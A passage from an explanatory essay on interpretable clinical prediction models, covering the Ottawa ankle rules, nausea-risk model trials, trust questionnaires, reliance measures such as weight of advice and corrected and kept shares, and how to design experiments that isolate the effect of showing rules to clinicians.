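The findings used in the rules detectably affected the decisions of about 92% of the physicians, compared with 13% for the other predictive findings and 5% for the irrelevant ones. The physicians therefore seem to have decided much as the rules recommend and to have largely ignored other information that predicts fractures. But they may not have been applying the rules consciously. A physician may have learned during training to press on the bone and ask about walking, and since forgotten where the habit came from.

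Elsewhere, many doctors are familiar with the rules but don't know all the criteria or apply them consistently. In a survey of 74 urgent care and emergency physicians in Riyadh, summarized in the trade journal JUCM, about 96% were familiar with the Ottawa rules and 70% reported using them, but only 36.5% applied them consistently. Only 57% recognized tenderness at the back edge of the outer ankle bone as a criterion.

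That gap could matter for patients. One of the most common mistakes in the 1995 trial was failing to press along the whole lower 6 cm of that same edge, where some fractures come to the surface. A doctor who skips this step can believe she is following the rules and still send home a patient with a broken ankle.

So even when a rule is this short, doctors who are familiar with it may not recall it correctly or use it. Nobody could expect a doctor to memorize 80 clauses, so a Tsetlin machine would need software to show the relevant ones at the right time.

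### Showing a risk or recommending an action

Stiell and colleagues suggested in 1995 that the Ottawa rules succeeded partly because they end in a simple choice, X-ray or no X-ray, which a busy doctor may find easier to use than a probability of fracture. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) compares two later studies at a Dutch university hospital that tested a similar idea with a prediction model for nausea and vomiting after surgery.

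The model is a weighted sum of seven inputs, and anyone can read it:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where

z = 0.12 − 0.017 × age + 0.36 (female) − 0.50 (smoker) + 0.60 (earlier nausea after surgery, or motion sickness) + 0.48 (high-risk surgery) + 0.35 (inhaled anaesthetic) − 1.16 (outpatient)

For a 40-year-old woman who doesn't smoke, gets motion sickness and has an inhaled anaesthetic for a low-risk operation as an inpatient, z is 0.75 and her risk is about 68%.

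In the first study, the researchers randomised 79 anaesthetists, who treated about 12,000 patients. Half of the anaesthetists saw each patient's risk on the screen throughout the operation, without advice on what to do about it. They also attended sessions on how the model calculates a risk. The others worked as usual.

The anaesthetists who saw the risks changed their prescribing, especially for patients at high risk. Among the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risks, 52% received at least two preventive measures, compared with 23% under usual care. Patients at low risk received slightly fewer preventive measures than usual. But overall, 41% of patients had nausea or vomiting when their anaesthetist saw the risks and 43% when the anaesthetist didn't, which was not a significant difference (odds ratio 0.97, 95% CI 0.87 to 1.10).

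The second study, *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (2015), added a treatment recommendation to the predicted risk. It covers 1,483 inpatients treated before or after the change. After the change, anaesthetists gave about one extra anti-nausea drug for every two higher-risk patients, and the odds of nausea and vomiting fell by 40% (odds ratio 0.60, 95% CI 0.43 to 0.83). If 43 in 100 patients were ill before the change, that would mean about 31 in 100 afterwards. Among high-risk patients, the odds fell by more than half.

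So the same model at the same hospital helped patients when it came with a recommendation, but had no detectable benefit without one. The recommendation may not explain the difference, because the second study wasn't randomised. Of its 42 senior anaesthetists, 34 had taken part in the first study and received its results. They may have prescribed more because they knew their earlier efforts had failed.

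In interviews and a survey, the anaesthetists gave a plausible reason for the difference. They said that turning a probability into a treatment decision takes mental effort, particularly for people who usually decide by intuition, and they thought a recommendation would reduce it. A learned rule that ends in "→ recurrence" still leaves the doctor to decide whether to book an earlier check-up, change the treatment or do nothing.

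### Why better prescribing may not help patients

In the first nausea study, the model changed doctors' behaviour in the intended direction but made no visible difference to patients. Kappen and colleagues list three possible reasons and think more than one may apply.

First, the model may not have been accurate enough, since its AUROC was only 0.68. Doctors who follow such a model closely will give extra drugs to many patients who would have been fine without them. The doctors who saw the predictions were also compared with colleagues who, without seeing them, already gave more drugs to higher-risk patients.

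Second, the change in prescribing may have been too small. Because low-risk patients received fewer preventive measures, the average patient in the group with risk predictions got only about 0.1 more than a patient under usual care. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that each drug prevents about a quarter of cases. At that rate, 0.1 extra drugs per patient would lower the overall figure of 43% by about one percentage point, a difference that could easily go undetected even in a trial of this size.

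Third, the drugs may have worked less well than expected. In the highest-risk tenth, patients received an average of about half a drug more with the predictions, which should have prevented nausea in roughly eight of every 100 patients. Among those with complete follow-up, nausea rates were 68% with the predictions and 69% without. The group was small, so chance could have hidden part of a benefit. But earlier drug trials had often enrolled narrower groups, such as women having keyhole surgery, and the drugs may work less well in other patients.

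The researchers couldn't separate these explanations because they tested the model, the doctors' decisions and the drugs together. The same problem would arise with a readable model. Even if doctors followed clause C149 perfectly and checked the right patients more often, those patients would benefit only if finding a recurrence earlier led to better treatment.

### No trial hid the rule

None of these trials can show how much of the effect came from doctors being able to read the rule. Every group that received the advice also received its logic, along with lectures, posters, policies or reminders, while the control groups received neither the advice nor the logic. To isolate the effect of readability, a trial would need a third group of doctors who entered the same findings into a computer and saw only "X-ray" or "no X-ray". If X-rays fell just as much in that group, the reduction could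 be attributed to the advice rather than to doctors being able to read the rule.

Readability probably has some value in the ankle rules because they tell the doctor what to examine. Even if a computer applied the rules, the doctor would need to know to check the back edge of the bone to enter an accurate finding. In 1995, doctors could also use the rules with just a card. These advantages are real, but supporters of readable models usually claim different ones. The Ottawa trials didn't test whether doctors used the logic to notice when the rule was wrong.

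The 1995 study contains one hint that some doctors used their understanding of the rules to recognize when a result was unreliable. In six of the 1,090 important fractures in the second year, the doctor had judged the rules to be negative but ordered an X-ray anyway, mostly because of severe swelling. Swelling can make it impossible to feel the bone, and a doctor who knows that the rule depends on feeling the bone can see why its result is unreliable. But a doctor who saw only "no X-ray" might have been just as suspicious of a badly swollen ankle, and six cases are too few to show whether knowing the rules made a difference.

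In the first nausea study, the anaesthetists had been taught how the model worked, but outcomes did not improve. Kappen and colleagues nevertheless recommend telling doctors which inputs a model uses and why. They argue that a doctor who sees only a black box may choose the wrong treatment, and the model may then do more harm than good. This is reasonable, but their two studies didn't compare doctors given such an explanation with doctors given the same predictions without one. They acknowledge that researchers still need to find out how best to explain a model to doctors.

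### Can a less accurate model be better for patients?

London has called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless there is good reason to expect benefits that make up for the lost accuracy. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that a blanket preference for accuracy could be just as lethal. A model affects patients only through what doctors do with it, so a less accurate model that doctors use well may help patients more than a more accurate one that they ignore.

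Hatherley and colleagues argue that if clinicians prefer models they can understand, developers have a reason to build them even if the preference is irrational, because an unused model helps nobody. They also argue that the preference may be rational. They cite research on "algorithm aversion", people's tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. Experts are especially prone to it, as are people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake or who find it opaque. Like Rudin, they don't think explanations added afterwards solve the problem, and they note that if Rudin is right about accuracy, using a readable model may mean losing little or none.

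A simple calculation shows when the argument works. Suppose doctors are right for a share *d* of patients on their own, the model is right for a share *m*, and doctors follow it for a share *f* of patients, whether or not it is right. Then

share of correct decisions = *d* + *f* × (*m* − *d*)

Suppose doctors alone are right 75% of the time, an opaque model 90% and a readable one 85%. If doctors follow the opaque model for half of their patients and the readable one for 80%, they will be right 82.5% of the time with the opaque model and 83% with the readable one. If they followed the opaque model for 60% of their patients, they would be right 84% of the time with it. With these accuracies, doctors will be right more often with the readable model only if they follow it more than one and a half times as often as the opaque one.

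The argument is therefore valid, but it depends on how much more often doctors follow a model they can read. The trials don't provide that figure, and the CT Head Rule shows that doctors may disregard even an accurate, short and entirely readable rule.

Readable rules could also help doctors follow the model mainly when it is right, a benefit the formula leaves out. A readable model could then be the better choice even if doctors followed it no more often than the opaque one. But in the apartment experiments, people who could see the model's formula were mostly worse at correcting its large mistake, so a developer can't assume this benefit when giving up accuracy for readability.

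The nausea studies support Hatherley and colleagues' general point, because the same model, with the same accuracy, had different results depending on how the hospital used it. They give less support to readability. The apparent improvement came with a recommendation, and a hospital can add a recommendation to an opaque model just as easily.

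## How can understanding, trust and reliance be measured?

Readable rules can make up for lost accuracy if they help clinicians follow a model mainly when it is right. Researchers can measure directly whether rules have this effect, but many have measured something easier, such as how much clinicians say they trust the model. Rules can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### Testing understanding

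A test of understanding needs questions with right answers. The made-up rule list for bladder cancer can supply some examples:

1. If the patient had more than three tumours and the surgeon was not a consultant, the risk is 70%.
2. Otherwise, if the patient stayed in hospital for more than three days, the risk is 55%.
3. Otherwise, if the patient had more than three tumours, the risk is 45%.
4. Otherwise, the risk is 20%.

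| Test | Sample question | Answer | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | A trainee removed two tumours from Ann, who stayed five days. Will the model give her a risk of 70%, 55%, 45% or 20%? | 55% | 25% |
| Name the deciding condition | What raised Ann's risk above 20%: her tumours, her surgeon or her stay? | her stay | 33% |
| Find a change that matters | A trainee removed five tumours from Beth, who stayed five days. What would change her risk: having four tumours, having a consultant or staying two days? | having a consultant | 33% |
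| Find a planted fault | Rule 3 now gives a risk of 5%, but the clinician doesn't know this. Which of the four rules is faulty? | rule 3 | 25% |

The question about Beth tests whether the reader understands the order of the rules. Someone who thinks every matching rule counts will probably choose the shorter stay, but rule 1 already gives Beth a risk of 70%, so the length of her stay doesn't affect the prediction.

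The guessing scores apply when each answer is right equally often. If the model gives 70 of 100 test patients a risk of 20%, a person who always answers "20%" will score 70% without reading a rule. Researchers can prevent this by choosing equal numbers of patients for each output. They also need enough questions, since about one guesser in six will get at least seven of ten yes-or-no questions right.

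Clinicians can answer many test questions from medical knowledge, so a score above chance doesn't prove that they understood the rules. A better baseline is the score of similar clinicians who haven't seen the rules. The test should also include patients for whom the model's prediction is medically surprising, because medical knowledge alone would lead to the wrong answer.

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, recommend asking people who predict a model's output how confident they are in each prediction and why they made it. The reasons take longer to analyse, but they can show that someone predicted the right output for the wrong reason.

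Hoffman and colleagues also list a "glitch detector" task, in which people search for planted faults. Researchers need to count false alarms, because a clinician who marks every rule as faulty will find every fault. If two of 20 rules have planted faults, a clinician who marks ten rules at random will, on average, find one fault and wrongly mark nine sound rules. Even a good score may not extend to other kinds of faults, since researchers can plant only those they have thought of. Clinicians who spot a reversed threshold might miss a problem like the low coma scores caused by breathing tubes.

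It is safer to test understanding in several ways than in one. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting what it would do, and another in which people could run a simulated industrial process well while misunderstanding how it worked. They also warn that people overestimate how well they understand complex systems. This fits the diabetes experiment, where the correlation between how well people felt they understood and how well they did when tested was near zero. Asking people to explain the system in their own words can correct this overestimate.

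### Questionnaires about trust

Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020), in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness*, argue that people will reject a model's advice if they don't understand or trust the model. Many researchers share this view, so they ask clinicians about their trust.

The most widely used trust questionnaire is a scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems in general. It has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust. Jian and colleagues treated distrust as the opposite of trust, so many researchers reverse the five distrust ratings and average all 12 into one score.

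Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested whether a trust scale works for AI. They showed 1,485 people in the United States two videos each, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One system worked well and the other failed badly. The bad chatbot, for instance, stated that the sky is brown. The scale easily separated good systems from bad ones, with an average trust rating of 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one.

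But the single score did not fit the answers well. A model with separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better, although it missed one of the team's targets for a good fit (its RMSEA was 0.103, and the target was below 0.06). The correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70, compared with about −0.95 in the original study. Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to report the two scores separately, but acknowledge that the split may be partly due to people misreading negative statements.

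The difference matters for a new clinical model. Suppose one doctor has never used it and averages 2 on both trust and distrust. Another has used it for a year, trusts it for most patients but distrusts it for the very old, and averages 5 on trust and 6 on distrust. Their combined scores are almost the same, 3.7 and 3.8, although the second doctor knows far more about when to rely on the model.

Nicolson and colleagues asked about trust and distrust separately in their study of gestational age. After the clinicians saw explanations, average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, while agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1. Neither change was statistically significant with ten participants, but the change in distrust came closer (*p* = 0.084, compared with 0.45 for trust). Researchers who ask only about trust could miss such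 a change.

Other questionnaires measure satisfaction with the explanation. Hoffman and colleagues' scale includes statements about whether the explanation seems complete, has enough detail and helps the user judge when to trust the system. To validate the scale, they asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers whether each statement was essential. Eight students and junior researchers then used it to rate good and deliberately bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good explanations scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

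A satisfied user may also be wrong about the model. Satisfaction on this scale means how far people feel that they understand the system, so the misleading rules in Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment could have scored very well.

Many studies use a single rating instead of a scale. Brown and colleagues, for example, asked clinicians how far they agreed that an explanation had increased their trust. Scharowski and colleagues generally advise against single ratings for something as complex as trust, and against questionnaires that researchers write for one study, because nobody has checked what they measure and their results are hard to compare across studies.

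But clinicians have little time. Brown and colleagues' survey took 48 minutes on average, and only 39 of the 62 people who started it finished. Each participant rated 15 explanations, so a 12-statement scale after each one would have required 180 answers about trust alone. A reasonable compromise is to ask one or two questions after each case and use a full scale partway through and at the end, which is close to what Hoffman and colleagues recommend.

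Ratings of different qualities may also measure much the same thing. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), explanations that people rated highly on one quality, such as trust, tended to get high ratings on others, such as understandability. If clinicians answer this way, the explanation they rate highest for trust, understanding and clarity may simply be the one they like best.

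None of the validation studies described here tested clinicians judging a clinical prediction model. Scharowski and colleagues leave medical diagnosis to future work. A doctor's trust rating may also reflect whether a regulator approved the model or a respected colleague uses it, and the scale doesn't separate these influences from the model itself. A trust scale alone also doesn't measure the effect of an explanation, as *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) points out about the scale by Hoffman and colleagues. To measure that effect, researchers have to compare ratings with and without the rules.

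### Weight of advice

Reliance is behaviour, so researchers can observe it. When the clinician's answer is a number, such as a risk or an age, the usual measure is weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the model's prediction. If a doctor first estimates a 30% risk of recurrence, the model predicts 70%, and the doctor settles on 40%, the weight of advice is (40 − 30) ÷ (70 − 30) = 0.25, so she moved a quarter of the way. A value of 0 means she didn't move, and 1 means she adopted the model's answer. The value is negative if she moved away from the advice and above 1 if she moved past it. In Panigutti and colleagues' heart attack study, the median was 0.31 when the advice came with an explanation.

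The formula can give extreme values when the first estimate is close to the advice. If the doctor starts at 68%, the model predicts 70% and she ends at 60%, her weight of advice is −4, which could distort her group's average. If she starts at exactly 70%, the formula divides by zero. Nicolson and colleagues therefore left out images for which the clinician's first estimate was within a week of the model's. For the remaining images, the average weight of advice was 0.65 when clinicians saw only the model's estimate and 0.71 when they also saw an explanation, but the difference was not significant.

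The same average weight of advice can also come from very different behaviour. A group with an average of 0.5 may contain doctors who always move halfway towards the model's prediction, or doctors who adopt half of its predictions and ignore the rest. More importantly, weight of advice doesn't depend on whether the advice is right, so a display that makes doctors move further towards every prediction will raise it, however many predictions are wrong.

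### Corrected and kept answers

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that do take this into account. The clinician first decides alone, then sees the advice, with or without rules, and then decides again. Researchers who know the right answer can calculate two shares:

corrected share = wrong first answers that the clinician corrects after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice

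kept share = right first answers that the clinician keeps despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Schemmer and colleagues call these "relative AI reliance" and "relative self-reliance". A person with perfect judgment would score 100% on both. A low corrected share means under-reliance, and a low kept share means over-reliance.

Clinicians need to give a first answer before seeing the model's advice, because a clinician who agrees with the model may have reached the same conclusion alone. For this reason, Schemmer and colleagues leave out every case in which the first answer and the advice agree. Bergomi and colleagues' COVID-19 study had no first answers to compare with the advice.

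Some of those cases still matter to patients. If the doctor and the model make the same mistake, seeing a strange rule might alert her to both errors. Neither share would include this success, so researchers should report such cases separately.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. Ten used the corrected share and nine used the kept share. Others used a broader measure of over-reliance, which counts any wrong final answer that follows wrong advice, even if the person's first answer was also wrong. Results reported as "over-reliance" may therefore not be comparable across studies. In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were novices at the task.

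Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on about 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was right about half of the 16 reviews each person saw. For some participants, it also highlighted the words that had influenced its prediction. The corrected share was 30% without highlighting and 39% with it, a difference of borderline significance (*p* = 0.05). The kept share was 72% without highlighting and 69% with it, not a significant difference.

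Without highlighting, people switched to the AI's answer in 30% of the cases where switching was right and 28% of those where it was wrong. They kept most of their right answers because they rarely changed any answer, though Schemmer and colleagues interpret the 72% they kept as a sign that they could recognize wrong advice. With highlighting, people switched in 39% and 31% of these cases, so they may have become better at telling good advice from bad. This evidence is weak, though, because the share of right answers they kept could have fallen by as much as about ten percentage points without the study detecting it.

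Either share alone can therefore be misleading. Someone who always follows the model has a corrected share of 100% and a kept share of 0%, and someone who never follows it has the reverse. With yes-or-no decisions, researchers can check for better judgment by adding the two shares and subtracting 100%. The result is the difference between how often people switch when they should and how often they switch when they shouldn't. It is zero for anyone who always follows the model, always ignores it or tosses a coin.

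### A net gain with more over-reliance

Suppose doctors make yes-or-no decisions about recurrence, first without rules and then, for similar patients, with them. In each condition, the doctor's initial answer is wrong and the model's advice is right in 40 cases, and the reverse is true in 20.

| | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers corrected, out of 40 | 20 (50%) | 28 (70%) |
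| Right first answers kept, out of 20 | 14 (70%) | 10 (50%) |
| Correct final answers, out of 60 | 34 | 38 |

With the rules, the doctors correct eight more mistakes and abandon four more right answers, a net gain of four correct decisions. But over-reliance also grows. When the model is wrong, the doctors now give up half of their right answers, compared with 30% before. Reporting only accuracy would make the rules look like a success and hide this increase.

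The rules also didn't make the doctors better at judging the model's advice. Without rules, the doctors switched to the model's answer in 50% of the cases where it was right and 30% of the cases where it was wrong. With rules, the figures were 70% and 50%. Both rose by 20 percentage points, so the rules only made the model more persuasive.

The net gain exists only because right advice was twice as common as wrong advice in these 60 cases. The next table keeps the doctors' behaviour the same and changes the mix:

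| Cases with right advice | Cases with wrong advice | Extra mistakes corrected | Extra right answers lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 8 | 4 | +4 |
| 30 | 30 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 20 | 40 | 4 | 8 | −4 |

A hospital could easily have a different mix from the experiment. The model may be less accurate for its patients, or its doctors may be more skilled and give fewer first answers that need correcting. The two errors may also differ in how much harm they do. If losing a right answer does twice as much harm as failing to correct a wrong one, the benefit disappears even in the original mix, because four losses do as much harm as eight corrections prevent.

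Experiments have produced similar patterns. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw examples had a higher corrected share than those who saw feature-based explanations, but a lower kept share than those who saw no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant. People followed advice more often with explanations, and the increase did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice. So overall appropriate reliance improved without evidence that people were better at recognizing errors.

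Even ideal rules may not raise the kept share to 100%. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish errors with a pattern from random ones. A doctor could learn from the rules that a model goes wrong when patients stay in hospital for social reasons, but nothing she could read would warn her about a random error.

### The measure in the gestational-age study

The corrected and kept shares can be calculated only when answers are clearly right or wrong. An estimate of a fetus's age is almost always wrong by at least a day or two, so Nicolson and colleagues instead counted reliance as appropriate if the clinician moved towards a model estimate that was more accurate than her own first estimate, or did not move towards one that was less accurate. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) had similarly defined appropriate reliance as relying on a system where it is more accurate than people.

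This measure avoids an arbitrary cut-off for a "correct" age, but it can give odd results. Suppose a fetus is 200 days old, the clinician first estimates 196 days and the model estimates 206. The clinician's error is smaller, so by this measure she should ignore the model. If she changes her estimate to 200 days, the correct age, that counts as over-reliance. Nicolson and colleagues state that the measure is for assessing whether relying on the model was justified, not whether the estimate improved. It also doesn't account for how far the clinician moved, so a change of one day counts as much as adopting the model's estimate.

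It is easy to score well on this measure when the model is much more accurate than the clinicians, as it was here. The model's average error was 9.4 days, less than half the clinicians' average error when they worked alone. A clinician who moved towards every prediction would be counted as relying appropriately whenever the model was closer to the truth. The clinicians' scores for appropriate reliance would be easier to interpret alongside the score for blindly following the model.

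Reporting under-reliance (ignoring a better estimate from the model) separately from over-reliance (accepting a worse one) helps show which error is more common. Without explanations, the clinicians' rates of the two errors did not differ significantly. When this model's estimates came with explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance.

### Why ratings cannot replace behaviour

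A trust rating can't show whether a clinician relies on a model appropriately, because it describes her attitude to the model as a whole, while appropriate reliance depends on what she does for each patient. For example, two doctors might both rate their trust at 5 out of 7 and follow the model for 80 of 100 patients, but one overrides it for the 20 patients it gets wrong and the other for 20 it gets right.

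Ratings of trust and reliance don't predict very well how often people follow advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the AI did agree with it more often (*r* = 0.425), but their ratings explained only about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel experiment, highlighting changed how often people corrected their mistakes, but average trust was nearly identical with it (4.40 on a seven-point scale) and without it (4.45). In the strep throat study by Gomez and colleagues, clinicians agreed more often with the AI than with the Centor score, even when they trusted the AI less.

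Raees and Papangelis give some reasons for the gap. People may trust a system because it usually agrees with them, or rely on one they don't trust because they have no alternative. Clinicians may also not know what influenced them. Nicolson and colleagues cite a study by Nagendran and colleagues in which clinicians' ratings of how useful an explanation was did not correlate with how much it influenced their prescriptions.

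In the gestational-age study, however, clinicians who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to improve more (*r* = −0.74 between the rating and the change in error), so it is still worth asking clinicians how helpful they find explanations.

Tests of understanding can't replace measuring behaviour either. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, 2025) reports an argument from earlier research that neither people's opinions of a system nor their ability to predict its output is a good guide to how well they perform with it. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, for example, people who saw the simple formula were best at predicting the model's output but often worse at correcting its biggest mistake.

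Ratings are still useful because clinicians may refuse to open a system they distrust. Their comments can also help explain why reliance changed. A study that measures only behaviour might show that doctors ignored the rules, but not whether they found the rules confusing, obvious or wrong.

### Confidence, time and workload

Researchers can also test whether rules make clinicians' confidence more accurate. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often clinicians are right. A doctor who is "90% sure" of each of 50 decisions but gets only 40 right is overconfident by ten percentage points. An overconfident doctor may not ask for a second opinion.

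A doctor who is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence for every patient is perfectly calibrated, but her answers don't show which decisions to check. Researchers should therefore also compare doctors' average confidence in their right decisions with their average confidence in their wrong ones. If rules raise both equally, doctors have become more confident but no better at telling which of their decisions are right.

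Rating scales make calibration harder to measure, because a 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to a particular chance of being right. Nicolson and colleagues used such a scale, and the clinicians who found the explanations helpful gave more ratings of 2 and 4 and fewer of 3 after seeing them. The researchers suggest that these clinicians were using the explanations to calibrate their confidence. But a wider spread is an improvement only if the estimates rated 4 were more accurate than those rated 2.

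Even the direction of an effect can be unclear. Schemmer and colleagues write that people's confidence rose more when the advice came with highlighting, but their table shows a rise of 0.06 points with highlighting and 0.19 without it.

Decision time shows whether an explanation slows clinicians down. In Nicolson and colleagues' study, clinicians spent an average of 17.2 seconds on an image with the model's estimate and 19.6 seconds when they also had an explanation, but the difference was not significant. Small delays can add up, since an extra 20 seconds for each of 30 patients takes ten minutes. But clinicians may take longer because they are thinking carefully or because they are confused, and they may be quicker because the rules are clear or because they didn't read them. Researchers can learn more by recording whether clinicians opened the rules and by comparing times for right and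 wrong advice, since a doctor who slows down mainly when the model is wrong has probably noticed a problem.

Extra tasks can make times hard to compare. Nicolson and colleagues could not compare these times with those for unaided estimates, because clinicians making unaided estimates also had to mark the image and list the features they had used.

Workload is the effort a task requires. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire such as the NASA Task Load Index, which includes questions about mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that their unfamiliar explanations took extra effort to interpret, but they didn't measure workload.

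A low workload can be a bad sign if clinicians achieved it by accepting every prediction. Some extra effort may be useful. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice, among the methods that have improved appropriate reliance. Effort that is acceptable in a quiet half-hour study may be too much at the end of a night shift, so a workload score from such a study is weak evidence of whether doctors would keep reading the rules on a ward.

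## How should an experiment isolate the effect of showing rules?

A hospital that already has a rule-based classifier may want to know whether to show doctors its rules. The predictions will be the same either way, so an experiment should hold them constant and change only the screen. A hospital with an accurate opaque model may instead want to know whether to replace it with a readable one that makes more mistakes. Replacing it would change both the predictions and the screen, and doctors might gain from the rules but lose more from the extra mistakes. An experiment designed for one of these choices can give the wrong answer to the other.

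The apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues show how to keep predictions constant. The team copied the weights for bathrooms and floor area from the two-input model into the eight-input model, and nearly all the apartments they chose had the same rounded price under both models. This is easier with a rule-based classifier, because one model can supply the predictions for every screen, with or without the rules.

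The first two experiments also included people who saw no model. People with a model priced ordinary apartments more accurately than this group, but did worse on a one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment that the model overpriced. Without the no-model group, the researchers could not have known that having a model made people's pricing of that apartment worse.

### Five groups of clinicians

An experiment on showing rules could randomly assign clinicians to five groups. All the groups would judge the same patients, and all but one would see the same predictions.

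| Screen | Compared with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Patient record only | | |
| Prediction | record only | the effect of the prediction |
| Prediction and empty explanation | prediction | the effect of having any explanation |
| Prediction and rules | prediction | the full effect of adding the rules |
| Prediction and rules | empty explanation | the effect of what the rules say |
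| Prediction and attributions | prediction and rules | whether attributions work better than rules |

The hospital's choice depends on how rules compare with the prediction alone. If the empty explanation changes decisions as much as the rules do, the content of the rules probably isn't responsible for the change. Jacobs and colleagues used a placebo of this kind, but it was a single sentence, so it took less time to read than a set of rules would. A better placebo would be about as long as the rules and contain only background, such as how the hospital stores its records.

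The attributions and the rules should describe the same classifier, and designers should put equal effort into both displays. Otherwise the experiment may compare a good chart with badly laid-out text.

### Right and wrong predictions

Every clinician should see both right and wrong predictions, and researchers should report the results for each separately. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* used this layout for a fact-checking task, with different explanations for different people but both correct and incorrect advice for everyone. These invented results show why it matters:

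| Screen | Correct decisions, right predictions | Correct decisions, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Record only | 70% | 50% |
| Prediction | 82% | 36% |
| Prediction and empty explanation | 84% | 34% |
| Prediction and rules | 88% | 42% |
| Prediction and attributions | 90% | 28% |

Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding rules improved doctors' decisions by six percentage points, whether the prediction was right or wrong. Adding attributions only made doctors follow the model more, which improved decisions by eight points when the prediction was right and worsened them by eight when it was wrong. Overall accuracy barely shows this difference. If the model is right for 80% of patients, doctors decide correctly 79% of the time with rules and 78% with attributions.

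The record-only group also helps show whether wrong predictions mislead doctors. The patients the model gets wrong may be difficult for doctors even without a model, so a low score on those patients doesn't prove that the prediction misled anyone.

Like the attributions in the table, the most detailed display in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* led people to follow the AI's advice more often, whether it was correct or incorrect. They followed 77.4% of correct advice, compared with 67.8% when they saw only the AI's overall advice, and overrode 35.4% of incorrect advice, compared with 43.8%.

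### Choosing the patients

Jacobs and colleagues created wrong advice by putting a poor drug at the top of the recommendations. That doesn't work for a rule-based classifier, because its rules would no longer lead to the prediction shown, and rewriting them to match would mean testing invented rules. Researchers should instead run the finished model on patients it wasn't trained on and use its actual mistakes.

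Researchers should also leave the rules as the model learned them. Van der Waa and colleagues wrote their rules by hand and refined the display over several rounds, which suited a general study of explanations. But a team that deletes odd thresholds from a real model's rules may remove clues that would have warned a doctor. Researchers can change the layout or wording if the logic stays the same and the hospital would use the same display.

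The mix of easy and difficult patients can change the result. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied a model that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations seemed better overall than the treatments doctors had given. That advantage seemed to disappear in complex cases under three of four definitions of complexity.

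The researchers then gave 228 intensive care doctors vignettes based on complex cases from real records. Doctors who saw the model's single recommended treatment made a best choice 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for doctors without advice, but the difference wasn't significant. Always following the recommendation would have led to a best choice 31.8% of the time. Many doctors who received poor advice chose a treatment close to the recommended one, so recording only whether they followed the advice would have missed part of its effect. Sivaraman and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what would have happened with simpler cases, so a study meant to guide a hospital should include both simple and complex ones.

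Researchers also need reference answers. In the sepsis study, five experienced specialists rated every possible treatment for each patient without seeing the model's output. For a model that predicts recurrence, researchers can score decisions against whether the cancer came back, but that isn't always a fair test of judgment. If a patient with a 20% risk relapses, even an excellent doctor might have expected her to stay well. Researchers can therefore also ask a panel which of the model's mistakes a careful doctor could have recognized from the record. The panel shouldn't see the predictions or the rules. Rules are most likely to help with the mistakes the panel identifies.

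The share of wrong predictions should be close to the model's real error rate. The bladder cancer model was right for about 80% of its test patients, so a clinician who judges 20 patients should see about four wrong predictions. A much higher share would teach clinicians to trust the model less than it deserves. Researchers can also tell every group that sees predictions how accurate the model is, as in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), where participants learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time.

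### Running the session

Researchers need each clinician's first answer to calculate the corrected and kept shares. They should collect these answers for all patients before introducing the model, because people who have seen a model's logic may use it in later "unaided" answers, as happened in the apartment pilot. The clinicians then assess the same patients again with their assigned screen. The record-only group should also assess them twice, since a second look alone may improve decisions.

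Asking participants to commit to an answer first could make the rules look safer than they are in a hospital that won't ask its doctors to do the same. In the apartment experiment that collected first answers, seeing the formula no longer made people worse at correcting the model's mistake. A large study could ask only half of each group for first answers and compare the halves.

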